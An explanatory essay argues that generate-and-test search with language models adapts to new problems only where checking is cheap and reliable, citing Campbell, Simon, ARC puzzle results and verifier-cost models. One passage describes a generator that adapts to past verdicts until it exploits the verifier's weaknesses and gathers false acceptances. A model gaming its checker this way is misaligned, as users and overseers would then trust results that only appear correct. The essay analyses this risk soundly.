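# Cheap verifiers as the precondition for adaptive search

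## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Generate-and-test is a way of solving problems in which one component proposes solutions and another checks them. Programmers have used it since the early days of artificial intelligence, in chess programs, planners and genetic algorithms. It matters again because a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue any text it is given, can propose many plausible answers to almost any question at little expense. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) finds the same template in code generation with unit tests (small programs that run code and compare the result with a known correct answer), in theorem proving with proof checkers, and in mathematical reasoning with trained models as checkers.

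The claim is that a loop of this sort, built from components that do not themselves learn, can adapt to an unfamiliar problem only where checking a result is reliable and takes few resources. Unit tests and formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, seem to meet that condition. Business strategy, public policy and much of science may not, and if the claim holds, more search will help little in those fields.

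### Twenty drafts of one function

A programmer wants a function that merges overlapping meetings in a calendar. Given one meeting from 9:00 to 10:00 and another from 9:30 to 11:00, it should return a single block from 9:00 to 11:00. She asks a language model for twenty versions. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, and the versions differ only because the model picks each word with some randomness. The model is called the generator, and each version is called a candidate.

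She has also written eight tests, each a small calendar with its correct answer, and a script runs every candidate on all eight. Suppose that six candidates crash, nine fail because they work only when the meetings arrive in order, and four lose a short meeting that falls inside a longer one. The one remaining candidate passes every test, so she keeps it. The test suite is the verifier, meaning whatever accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, and selection is keeping the one draft that passed and discarding the other nineteen.

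This procedure involved no learning, yet it produced a function that the model alone writes perhaps one time in twenty. If each draft has an independent 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of twenty is right, called the coverage, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) approximates coverage as 1 − e^(−pk) for k candidates that are each right with probability p, which approaches 1 as k grows. Even when the candidates include a right answer, a verifier is needed to find it.

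The programmer could also paste the failures back into the prompt, so that the next twenty drafts take account of unsorted calendars. Either way, she is running a generate-and-test loop. Such a loop is adaptive if it uses feedback from the problem itself to reach good solutions on problems that its components could not reliably solve in one attempt. ARC Prize (2025), which runs a contest on abstract visual puzzles, describes two clear cases. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. One contestant's loop writes candidate rules in plain English and another's writes them in Python. Both check the candidates against the puzzle's own example pairs and revise until a rule reproduces every pair.

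The surviving calendar function may still be wrong. If none of the eight tests includes a meeting that starts when another ends, the function might leave 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00 as two blocks where the programmer wanted one. A verifier's true acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate, and its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An oracle verifier never accepts a candidate that fails the goal as formally stated. Even a flawless proof checker, however, will accept a valid proof of a theorem that its user stated wrongly. The difference between what a verifier checks and what the user wants is the specification gap, which can be large even for an oracle verifier.

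If three drafts had passed, the programmer couldn't choose between them from pass-or-fail results alone. She would have to rank them, perhaps by speed or by how easily a colleague could read them. But if she only ranked the drafts, she would always get a winner, even when all twenty were wrong. Verifying them might leave her with none, and she would then know to keep looking.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) separates scoring candidates from verifying them and assigns a cost to each. In its model, a generator writes a candidate, a reward model (a trained model that outputs a number for quality) scores it at low cost, and a verifier returns yes or no at high cost. The total cost is the cost of generating and scoring one candidate times the number of candidates, plus the cost of one verifier call times the number of calls. The search may stop only after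 the verifier returns yes, so the scores determine which candidates go to the verifier and in what order. On competition mathematics and programming problems where at least one sampled answer was right, the paper's rule for dividing the budget always found a right answer. Its mean cost was 2.9 times lower in mathematics and 5.5 times lower in programming than that of the lowest-cost fixed schedule that also always found one.

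The rule's guarantee assumes that a higher score never goes with a lower chance of passing. Dughmi and colleagues prove that without some assumption of this kind, a search can be far less efficient than one that is given the relationship between scores and verdicts. Ranking can reduce the number of checks, but in this set-up it never replaces a check.

### Four premises

The claim breaks into four steps.

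1. A loop with fixed components can fit a new problem only through what it keeps from its trials.
2. What it keeps follows the verifier's verdicts, so the result serves the user's goal only as far as the verdicts do.
3. An unfamiliar problem needs many trials, so each check must be cheap.
4. Much valuable work has no check that is both cheap and reliable.

The argument depends on premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 is why it matters, because if nearly everything worth doing had a good check, a reader could accept the other premises and still have little reason to care.

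Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. If the weights cannot change, anything that adapts the loop to this problem must be in the surviving candidates or in the record of past attempts that goes into the next prompt. The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is more open to dispute, because a model might get something useful from its own failed attempts, or from what happened when they were tried, without a verdict.

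Sutton made an early, related argument in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). His "Verification Principle" holds that what an AI system can come to know, and keep correct, goes only as far as its own ability to check it. His example was Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which checked its own moves by searching ahead to see whether they led to good positions. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it judged positions with a scoring function that people had tuned and that it never assessed. Premise 2 makes the same point about loops in general, that a search inherits any flaws in the standard it uses.

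*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the chance of success for a loop that draws up to N candidates and returns an accepted one. If s is the probability that a candidate passes the verifier, and a is the probability that it passes and is also correct, the chance of success is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). This rises with N towards a/s, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, which is called the precision ceiling. In the calendar function example, 5% of drafts are correct. Suppose the tests pass every correct draft and one wrong draft in twenty. Then a is 0.05, s is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975, and the ceiling is about 51%. Even though the tests reject 95% of wrong drafts, almost half of the drafts they accept are wrong, and drawing more drafts doesn't change that share.

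Premise 3 combines arithmetic with an empirical guess. If a generator gets a problem right once in a thousand attempts, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Checking them all takes 50 minutes at one second per check, but about a year and a half of full-time work if an expert needs an hour for each. ARC Prize reported a milder real case in December 2025. A loop that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the score on one set of puzzles from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

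The empirical guess is that unfamiliar problems have success rates that low. Whether a verifier counts as "cheap" depends on how many trials are needed. A better generator needs fewer trials, so each check can use more resources. Premise 3 therefore gets weaker as models improve, at least for any given problem.

For premise 4, it helps to separate internal properties, which an expert could settle by examining the work, from external properties, which only later events can settle. Whether a proof has a gap is internal, while whether a new product will sell is external. Even internal properties can take a lot of work to check. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on scientists who hand research tasks to AI agents, argues that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify, because a checker has to rebuild the reasoning that someone doing the work would acquire along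 the way. This argument rests on how checking works. Premise 4 also needs a measurement of how much valuable work the argument covers, which the paper doesn't provide.

Cost also explains some of the shortage of verifiers. ARC Prize considers a domain reliably automatable once the underlying model knows enough about it and the task gives a verifiable feedback signal. It adds that collecting the knowledge and building the verifiers is expensive, specialised work. On that view, many domains lack a verifier only because nobody has paid for one yet. The obvious candidate for a cheap verifier is a learned judge, a model trained to grade answers.

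### Wei's verifier's law

The best-known statement in this area is a claim about training. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a post of July 2025, proposed that a task gets easier to train AI on in proportion to how "verifiable" it is, and that AI will solve every task that has a solution and an easy check. Wei, an AI researcher, spelled out "verifiable" as five properties:

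- objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time;
- low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as tightly as possible;
- continuous reward: it is easy to say which of many solutions are better, beyond which are right.

Wei's reason is that training adjusts a neural network's weights in many small steps, and a task with these properties allows a great many steps with a strong signal in each.

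A loop with fixed weights has no such steps, and the five properties matter for somewhat different reasons. Premise 3 requires speed and scale, and premise 2 requires low noise. A continuous score matters little in a loop that draws twenty drafts and stops, but a lot in one that builds its next drafts on the best of the last, because a simple "fail" doesn't show which failures came close. Universal agreement matters less. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* proves that where people disagree about the right answer, no verifier that gives one fixed verdict per answer can be perfectly accurate across the whole set of tasks, but a search on behalf of one user only has to satisfy that user.

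Search needs a stricter kind of verifiability than training does, a difference Kim identifies in *rethinking verifiability*. Sometimes the problem to be solved can itself be checked, as with a coding task that comes with tests. In other cases, only a collection of related problems can be checked, and only with privileged information, as when a trainer has the answers to old competition questions. Training can use either kind. Search on a new problem requires the problem itself to be checkable, since nobody has the answer to an open question. A field can therefore be excellent for training but poor for search.

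Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs against a numerical score, which works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. In ordinary machine learning, success on the training problems alone counts as a failure to generalise. Wei points out that this doesn't matter for an unsolved and valuable problem, because people only want one answer to that problem. He writes this as "train=test", and in this case his law becomes a statement about search.

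The more confident half of Wei's claim is that AI will solve whatever is easy to verify, which would make a good verifier sufficient. The claim about loops is that a good verifier is necessary. A long run of successes on checkable problems supports Wei's claim but doesn't show that loops need a good verifier. Wei's evidence also has a selection problem. He observes that AI has so far solved most benchmarks and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to verify, but he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few cases that would show what happens without a good verifier.

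### "Easier than solving" and "easy"

People often defend optimism about verifiers by saying that verification is easier than generation, which is true of some problems but not others. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which is practically impossible, although checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second. He adds that an unreliable generator is tolerable when checking is that much easier. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers of other models' answers and found that some tasks, including Sudoku, were much easier to check than their difficulty would suggest, while others took essentially the same knowledge to check as to solve. Factual recall is the clearest example of the second kind, because a model that cannot recall who won an election cannot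 tell whether an answer naming the winner is right.

Even where checking a solution is easier than writing one, a search loop needs a checker that is accurate in absolute terms. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to very hard mathematics problems and grade their own steps, then compared those grades with human annotations. The models consistently graded a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a grader that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the solver, so the result shows only that the models graded better than they would have by approving everything.

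The alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano have disagreed over this for years as part of a debate about whether people can safely delegate AI safety research to AI systems. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traced most of their differences to one belief that he ascribed to Christiano, that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks it is generally hard. He wrote that most goods in his house turn out, on close study, to have flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid, and that manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers do not notice. When asked about computational complexity, he gave the example of choosing a fridge. He could not write down any test that a fridge passes if and only if it is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and more computing power would not help him write one.

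Several commenters objected that this was the wrong target. They said Christiano's claim was the comparative one, and that hidden flaws in a fridge count against it only if building a better fridge is easier than noticing the flaws. Christiano did not reply there, so the attribution remains Wentworth's guess. The objection seems a correct reading of Christiano to many who know his work. A generate-and-test loop, though, depends on Wentworth's stronger proposition. A buyer who can check a fridge more easily than she can build one still cannot search through 3,000 fridges if each check takes a month and misses the faults she would care about.

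An earlier exchange between the two, in 2022, is more directly relevant to the loop. Wentworth argued that generation can be easier than verification, since anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Christiano answered that a person who wants a halting program can reject any program that does not obviously halt and ask for another. This good reply also applies to the loop, because a verifier does not have to recognise every correct candidate, as long as it accepts some correct ones and no wrong ones. Rejecting correct candidates does mean more trials. If the calendar tests passed only one correct draft in ten, the programmer would need 200 drafts on average instead of 20.

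Wentworth replied that sending back the doubtful cases stops working against an adversary, who looks for candidates that seem obviously fine but aren't. A loop can create much the same pressure without an adversary. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* explains that a generator that adapts to past verdicts can end up searching for candidates that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, and that a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can then accumulate false acceptances as the loop reuses it.

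## How selection lets fixed components solve a new problem

The programmer's set-up doesn't change when she finds a calendar function that works. If she deleted her files and ran the loop again tomorrow, it would take about as many drafts as it did today. The only new thing that fits her problem is the file she kept. According to premise 1, every loop with fixed components adapts in this way.

The idea is much older than language models. Biologists use it to explain how a species adapts to its surroundings even though no animal redesigns itself. By the early 1960s, a psychologist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence had each applied it to thinking.

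### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell set out the general form in 1960. His last paper, published after his death in Evolution and Cognition (1997), reprints the core of the argument. Campbell named three necessary conditions: something that introduces variation, a consistent selection process, and a way to preserve and reproduce the selected variations. In the calendar loop, these are the randomness in the model's choice of words, the test suite, and the folder where the programmer saves her files. Without the randomness, she would get the same draft twenty times. If the tests changed from run to run, a pass would mean very little. Without the folder, she would lose the good draft.

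Campbell called the variation "blind", which is a weaker condition than random. He meant that trials are produced without foreknowledge of which ones will succeed. The draft that passed came from the same model and prompt as the drafts that crashed, and only running them revealed the difference. Campbell insisted on blindness because anyone who could have foreseen the success already had the knowledge and so gained none. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, notes that this is close to being true by definition. But Campbell also made the bolder claim that every real increase in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, which could turn out to be false.

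Campbell named this line of thought "evolutionary epistemology" (epistemology is the theory of knowledge) in 1974 but refused to be called its founder, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*. He later grew wary of loose comparisons with biology. The Romance languages, for example, vary, spread and split like species, but he wrote that Portuguese is in no way adapted to Portugal, and that Romanian would serve just as well there with a dozen or so extra words for gathering cork. Variation and retention produce a fit only to whatever does the selecting, and Portugal's landscape did not determine which verbs survived.

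Campbell compared killer whales and sharks, which have similar shapes because the laws of moving water selected both. The whale's descent from land mammals also influenced its form, and Campbell called such influences "co-selectors". A test suite has co-selectors too, since the calendar function that survives has to merge meetings correctly and also print times in whatever format the tests require. This is the mechanism behind premise 2, in which the search fits its result to everything the verifier responds to, whether or not the user cares about it.

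A selector is usually a substitute for a test that takes more time and resources. An animal that spits out a bitter leaf has rejected it by taste instead of by being poisoned. Campbell called such a substitute a "vicarious selector", an internal criterion that does in advance what an outside test would otherwise do. The preface to his paper in Evolution and Cognition applies this to learning: natural selection gave animals sensations of reward and punishment, which then favour useful behaviour within a single lifetime. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Vicarious Selectors* gives a simpler example, a crystal that acts as a template. The crystal holds molecules in arrangements that would have been stable anyway, so it speeds up a selection that would have happened without it.

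A verifier is a vicarious selector. The eight calendar tests take a fraction of a second and stand in for months of colleagues booking meetings. The programmer learned from earlier bugs which cases to test, and she may add a ninth test after someone complains, so experience selects the tests that select the drafts. Campbell described this as a nested hierarchy, in which, as Principia Cybernetica Web summarises it, a retained selector can itself vary and face selection.

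*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022) objects that Campbell never explained the relation that makes an inner process stand in for an outer one. The objection matters in practice for a search loop, because a check can be fast and reject many drafts without representing what the user wants. Someone has to have compared its results with what happened in use, and nobody has had the chance to do that on an unfamiliar problem. The programmer can borrow tests from other calendar programs, but a planner has much less to draw on when looking for a quick test of a policy that no country has tried.

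### Simon's safe

Herbert Simon came to the subject by writing with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw about early computer programs for proving theorems and playing chess. Newell and Simon called the simplest scheme of this kind generate-and-test, a name still in use. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described the search for a proof as a walk through a maze. The solver starts from axioms and known theorems, transforms them into new expressions, checks each for signs of progress, and then either continues or abandons that path. Simon thought that all human problem solving, "from the most blundering to the most insightful", was some mixture of trial and error and selectivity, and he expected harder and more novel problems to need more trial and error.

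The number of trials a search takes depends on whether there are signs of progress along the way. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings, giving 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. If the safe responds only to the full combination, a burglar will try half of them on average, which is 5 × 10¹⁹ trials. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time. Each dial then takes about 50 trials, and the whole safe takes about 500.

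The lock and the burglar's skill are the same in both cases. Only the feedback differs, and faster checking can't make up for that difference. A machine that tested a billion full combinations per second on the silent safe would still need about 1,600 years on average. A burglar who took a minute over each setting of the clicking safe would finish in a little over eight hours, even though each of his checks takes 60 billion times as long as the machine's. How much a check reveals therefore matters as well as the resources it uses, but premise 3 covers only the resources.

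The clicks help because the burglar can keep a partial result. In the same paper, Simon told a story about two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those, so he loses only the unit in his hands when he is interrupted. Simon calculated that with a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as the second. In problem solving, he wrote, a partial result that is recognisably closer to the goal serves as the stable unit.

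Few real problems are as easy to solve piece by piece as the defective safe. A dial that clicks is right regardless of the other nine, whereas a calendar function that passes seven tests may need a complete rewrite to pass the eighth. Simon suspected that the safe example overstates the saving, since in it all combinations are equally likely. Partial feedback can also mislead. Cziko gives the example of a blood-pressure drug that works slightly at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose and best at a high dose. Someone who starts low and accepts only small changes that improve the result will settle on the low dose and never find the high one. To avoid this, they would have to try some doses far from the current best, which means going back to blind variation for a while.

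Cziko also describes the opposite extreme, a thief trying to guess the PIN for a stolen bank card. Each wrong guess eliminates only one of the 10,000 possible PINs, without showing whether the thief is getting close. A search loop whose verifier returns only pass or fail has the same problem, unless its generator already favours good guesses.

### Programs that solve a puzzle

Puzzles from the ARC contest show how a modern loop gets its verifier from the problem itself. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs of grids. In each pair, the first grid contains several grey shapes, and in the second, one of those shapes has turned blue. The solver is then given a test grid of grey shapes and has to produce the second grid of that pair.

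The loop gives a language model the examples and prompts it to write programs that turn the first grid of each pair into the second. One program might colour the largest shape, another the leftmost, and a third the one with the most corners. A script runs every program on the three example inputs and compares the results with the given outputs, cell by cell. Most programs crash or colour the wrong shape, so the script discards them. It then runs a surviving program on the test grid and submits the result. Nobody has to know the rule in advance or write any tests.

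A program is very unlikely to pass a test of three examples by luck. With ten colours available, a ten-by-ten grid can be filled in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so a program that reproduces three such grids has almost certainly captured something real about the examples. It may still have captured the wrong thing. If the largest shape is also the leftmost in all three examples, a program that selects the largest shape and one that selects the leftmost will both pass. So will a program that stores the three answers and looks them up, which is useless on the test grid.

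In 2024 the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt used this method to achieve one of the best scores at the time on ARC's public leaderboard. According to ARC Prize, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate 2,048 programs for each puzzle, checked them against the example pairs, and scored 43%. The score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. But each doubling also required as many new programs as all the earlier ones combined. The experiment is a clear example of premise 1 because the method fitted a program, not the model, to each puzzle.

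Greenblatt's result also led someone to try a version in which later programs descend from the more successful earlier ones. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes this entry and calls its method "evolutionary test-time compute". Decades earlier, Cziko had distinguished this kind of process from selection among a fixed set of options. Someone at a locked door with ten keys can only try those ten, whereas a process that repeatedly varies and selects its best attempts can produce a new key.

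In the remaining case, several programs pass on the example pairs but disagree about the test grid. Suppose twelve pass, of which seven colour the largest shape, four colour the leftmost, and one has memorised the answers. The example pairs can't distinguish between them, because all twelve reproduce the pairs perfectly. If the correct rule is "largest" and the loop picks one of the twelve at random, it succeeds seven times in twelve. The precision ceiling in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* is based on this random selection.

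A majority vote would pick "largest" every time. That helps if "largest" is right, but if the answer is "leftmost", it reduces a one-in-three chance of being right to zero. The vote depends on how often the model wrote each rule. Preferring the shortest surviving program would depend instead on people's experience that simple rules tend to be the intended ones. Both are vicarious selectors, and they may be good ones, but neither adds evidence from this puzzle.

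The disagreement is still useful when the loop can get more information from someone, which an ARC solver can't. If two calendar functions pass all eight tests and differ only on back-to-back meetings, the programmer can decide that one case herself and so reject a whole group of drafts. Comparing the functions also reveals a gap in her tests that she didn't have to think of herself.

### What repeated sampling can reach

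All of this assumes that at least one of the candidate programs is good. The probability of that, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ for N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the same formula as for the twenty calendar drafts.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and it can be badly misleading when p is an average across problems. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, averages a 27% success rate per attempt on a standard set of mathematics problems. With p = 0.27, ten attempts per problem should solve 96% of them, but they actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. More attempts mostly fail on those 44 and are unnecessary on the easy ones.

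In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent answers per problem from models with fixed weights, on tasks in mathematics, formal proof and programming. To estimate coverage for a smaller number of attempts, k, they counted the correct answers drawn for each problem and calculated how often a random set of k answers would include at least one correct answer.

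One of Brown and colleagues' tasks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, with each project's own unit tests used to check repairs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43%. At the prices of the time, five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for about $11, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the same software framework, fixed 26.7% for $51. Any faults in the tests affect these figures. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results, though leaving those problems out made little difference.

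Weak models had the largest relative gains. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems after 10,000 attempts, and the much smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics. The mathematics result deserves some suspicion because the check covered only the final answer, and 10,000 guesses will hit many answers that are small whole numbers. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, but those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model, working on grade-school problems.

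For most models and tasks, coverage c after k attempts followed the curve c ≈ exp(akᵇ), where a and b are negative constants fitted to the data. Near full coverage, the share of unsolved problems therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. If every problem had the same p, that share would fall much faster. One would expect the slower decline if the problems included a long tail of very hard ones, and Schaeffer and colleagues gave this explanation in 2025.

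A cheap verifier is not sufficient, because the model must also be able to produce a correct solution. None of the eight Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion weights, solved any competitive programming problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues used the same tests that had identified Gemma's rare successes, and they suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training. If a model's chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is zero, then its chance of solving it in N attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, is zero for every N, and there is no correct solution for a verifier to select. ARC Prize therefore overstated the case in 2024 when it wrote that accuracy would keep rising with the logarithm of compute as long as the search had an external verifier containing the answer.

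p is hardly ever exactly zero. A language model usually gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any program, like the monkeys with typewriters in the old joke that gives the paper its title. But the probability of writing a whole program correctly shrinks quickly with length, because the probabilities of getting each symbol right multiply. If only one version of a 200-symbol program works, a model that gets each symbol right nine times in ten will write it about once in 1.4 billion attempts. A model that gets each symbol right 99 times in 100 will write it about once in seven or eight attempts. Real problems have many correct programs, which improves the odds, but the same multiplication is why a modest improvement in each step can take a model from hopeless to quite good.

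### How much of the adapting the generator does

That arithmetic also supports an objection to premise 1. If a better generator can cut the search from a billion attempts to eight, perhaps the generator does the adapting and selection only makes small corrections afterwards. The model is given a puzzle about shapes and writes programs about shapes, so even its first draft fits the problem to some degree before the loop has kept or rejected anything.

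Campbell credited successful beliefs to the process that weeds out bad ones, not to the competence of whatever produced them. He knew that people rarely guess at random, but he argued that an expert's good guesses come from knowledge that she or her predecessors gained through earlier trial and error. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell's 1974 work in holding that every case of "non-blindness" must be explainable in this way.

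This doesn't answer the objection. Even if past selection produced all of a model's skill, that skill would now be in the generator, which would still be using it to solve much of today's problem. Nor does all of the skill come from selection. The usual way of training a neural network calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, which Cziko classes as instruction rather than selection. His everyday example is a locksmith who pushes a blank key into a lock and files it where the lock has left marks, without needing a set of rival keys. Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that produces a fit must work by selection while it is running.

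Some of the feedback that search loops get resembles the marks on the locksmith's key. A model can use an error message that identifies the faulty line to decide where to make a change, which it can't do with a bare "fail". A loop that uses such messages learns more from the problem than whether an attempt passed, so the step from premise 1 to premise 2 is less secure for it than it appears to be for a loop that gets only pass or fail.

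*Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (Simonton, 2013) offers a better way to divide the credit between generation and selection. It describes each idea by its initial probability of being generated, its final usefulness, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about that usefulness. When the thinker knew a lot, the right idea comes early and selection adds little. By the coverage formula, with 100 attempts and a perfect verifier, a generator that is right 90% of the time gains at most ten percentage points. One that is right 5% of the time rises to over 99%, and one that is right once in 100,000 attempts rises from 0.001% to about 0.1%. Selection therefore helps most when the generator produces the right answer occasionally but not reliably.

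Brown and colleagues' results show that both the generator and the selection method matter. Gemma-2B had successes while Pythia scored zero on the same tests with the same number of attempts, so the generator made the whole difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 10,000 answers per mathematics problem, and at least one was right for 98.4% of the problems. When the researchers selected from those same answers by majority vote or with a reward model, the best method was right on only 41.4%. It had reached 40.5% with 100 answers per problem, so the other 9,900 added only 0.9 percentage points.

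Simon had already traced selectivity in problem solving to both feedback from the paths the solver tries and previous experience with similar problems, which can shorten the search or remove the need for it. A trained model brings a vast amount of such experience. Premise 1 therefore needs narrower wording. A fixed model can fit its first answer to a new problem by reading the problem, but whatever the loop achieves beyond that answer has to come from what it keeps from its trials.

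A more skilled generator wouldn't remove Gabora's (2013) objection, which is that Campbell's scheme shouldn't be applied to creative work at all. Her example is Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. She argues that each sketch changes the standards by which the artist judges the next, so the sketches can't count as rival members of one generation from which he picks the best. If she is right, such work fails Campbell's second condition, a consistent selection process. A loop could still produce a thousand sketches and rank them by the painter's original standard, but by the tenth sketch he might no longer want the winner. Calendar functions rarely, if ever, have this difficulty. A company's strategy might, if the directors work out what they want partly by looking at the plans in front of them.

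## What makes a verifier cheap

The programmer's calendar tests cost almost nothing to run and give a result within a second. She can run them on all twenty drafts at once, and a failed draft leaves her no worse off. Such tests make it easy to accept premise 3, that an unfamiliar problem needs many trials and each check must therefore be cheap. Other checks are cheap in only some of these respects. A farmer can try a hundred seed mixtures on small plots for little money, but she has to wait until harvest for the results. A barrister can write many closing speeches but can try only one of them on the jury.

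How cheap a verifier is depends on how much money each check costs, how long it takes, how many checks can run at once, and whether the searcher can go back to the start after a failure. The money is the easiest of these to calculate.

### The cost of a first success

Suppose that generating a candidate costs g, checking it costs v, and each candidate is right with probability p. The verifier makes no mistakes and the search stops at the first success. Let T be the average number of attempts. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the searcher where she started. So T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p, and the expected cost of a first success is

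(g + v) / p.

Suppose an expert charges $100 to check a draft that costs ten cents to generate. If one draft in a thousand is right, the first success costs about $100,000 on average. If half are right, it costs about $200. An expensive check is therefore affordable if the generator is right often enough. As long as checking is the main expense, a generator that is right ten times as often saves about as much as a check at a tenth of the price. Once generating is the main expense, cheaper checks save little. If a draft costs ten cents and a check costs one cent, making the check free saves only 9%.

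These are averages, and a searcher who wants a 95% chance of success has to budget for about three times as much. She also has to know that p is above zero. Suppose that half of her problems have a p of 10%, the other half have a p of zero, and she can't tell them apart. Her first draft on a new problem has a 5% chance of being right. After twenty failures, the chance that the problem is solvable has fallen from 50% to about 11%, and the next draft has only about a 1% chance of being right. Each check still costs the same, but it is now only about a fifth as likely to find a correct draft.

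This matters for the savings that Dughmi and colleagues reported, because they excluded the 33 of 60 competition mathematics problems for which none of 512 samples was right. A search that can stop only when the verifier accepts an answer would never end on a problem where it can't find a right one.

### When more candidates are worth having

A proof can be judged right or wrong, but people choosing a supplier or a job candidate often want the best of several usable options. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) models this kind of search as a row of closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value and a fee for opening it. The searcher knows the odds for every box, can stop at any time, and keeps the best prize she has found.

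Weitzman proved that she needs only one number for each box, its reservation value σ. It solves c = E[max(X − σ, 0)], where c is the fee, X is the unknown prize and E is the expected value. If she already holds a prize worth σ, the expected improvement from opening the box equals the fee. She should open the boxes from highest reservation value to lowest, and stop when her best prize is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

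*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) retells an example of Weitzman's with two boxes. Box A costs 15 to open and holds either 55 or 100, with equal odds. Box B costs 20 and holds 240 one time in five, and otherwise nothing. Box A has the lower fee and the higher average prize, but its reservation value is 70 and B's is 140, so the searcher should start with B. She then nets 78 on average, compared with 75 if she starts with A. A loop with a costly check should likewise start with the candidates that might be excellent, even if most of them turn out to be worthless.

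Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, applied the model to language models, which can supply a large number of candidates with the same odds. With N candidates, the average value of the best search, after fees, is

V = ∫₀^σ (1 − F(t)ᴺ) dt,

where F(t) is the chance that a candidate is worth no more than t. The formula rests on a result from 2016 by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Beyhaghi and Cai explain. The best searcher does exactly as well, on average, as someone who sees every prize for free but can collect no more than σ from any of them. The integral is the average of the best prize under that cap.

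Suppose a candidate is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. Then σ = 1 − √(2c), and the formula becomes V = σ − σᴺ⁺¹/(N + 1).

| Cost of a check | 1 candidate | 5 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.811 | 0.900 |
| 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

When a check costs 0.005, the searcher with 100 candidates keeps checking until she finds one worth at least 0.9. She makes about ten checks, spends 0.05 on them and ends up with a candidate worth 0.95 on average. When a check costs 0.125, she stops at the first candidate worth more than 0.5. She makes about two checks, spends 0.25 and ends up with a candidate worth 0.75 on average. At the higher cost she will almost never look at the last 95 candidates, so they are practically worthless to her.

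Cheap checks and plentiful candidates therefore raise each other's value, as Cunningham claimed. Cutting the fee per check from 0.125 to 0.005 is worth 0.12 to someone with one candidate, which is the saving on a single check, and 0.40 to someone with 100 candidates.

The costly check is even less worthwhile than the table suggests. A candidate picked at random and never checked is worth 0.5 on average, which is what the searcher with 100 candidates gets when each check costs 0.125. Weitzman's rules forbid taking a box unopened, but people often accept unchecked work. If the searcher can do that too, this search stops being worthwhile once a check costs 0.125.

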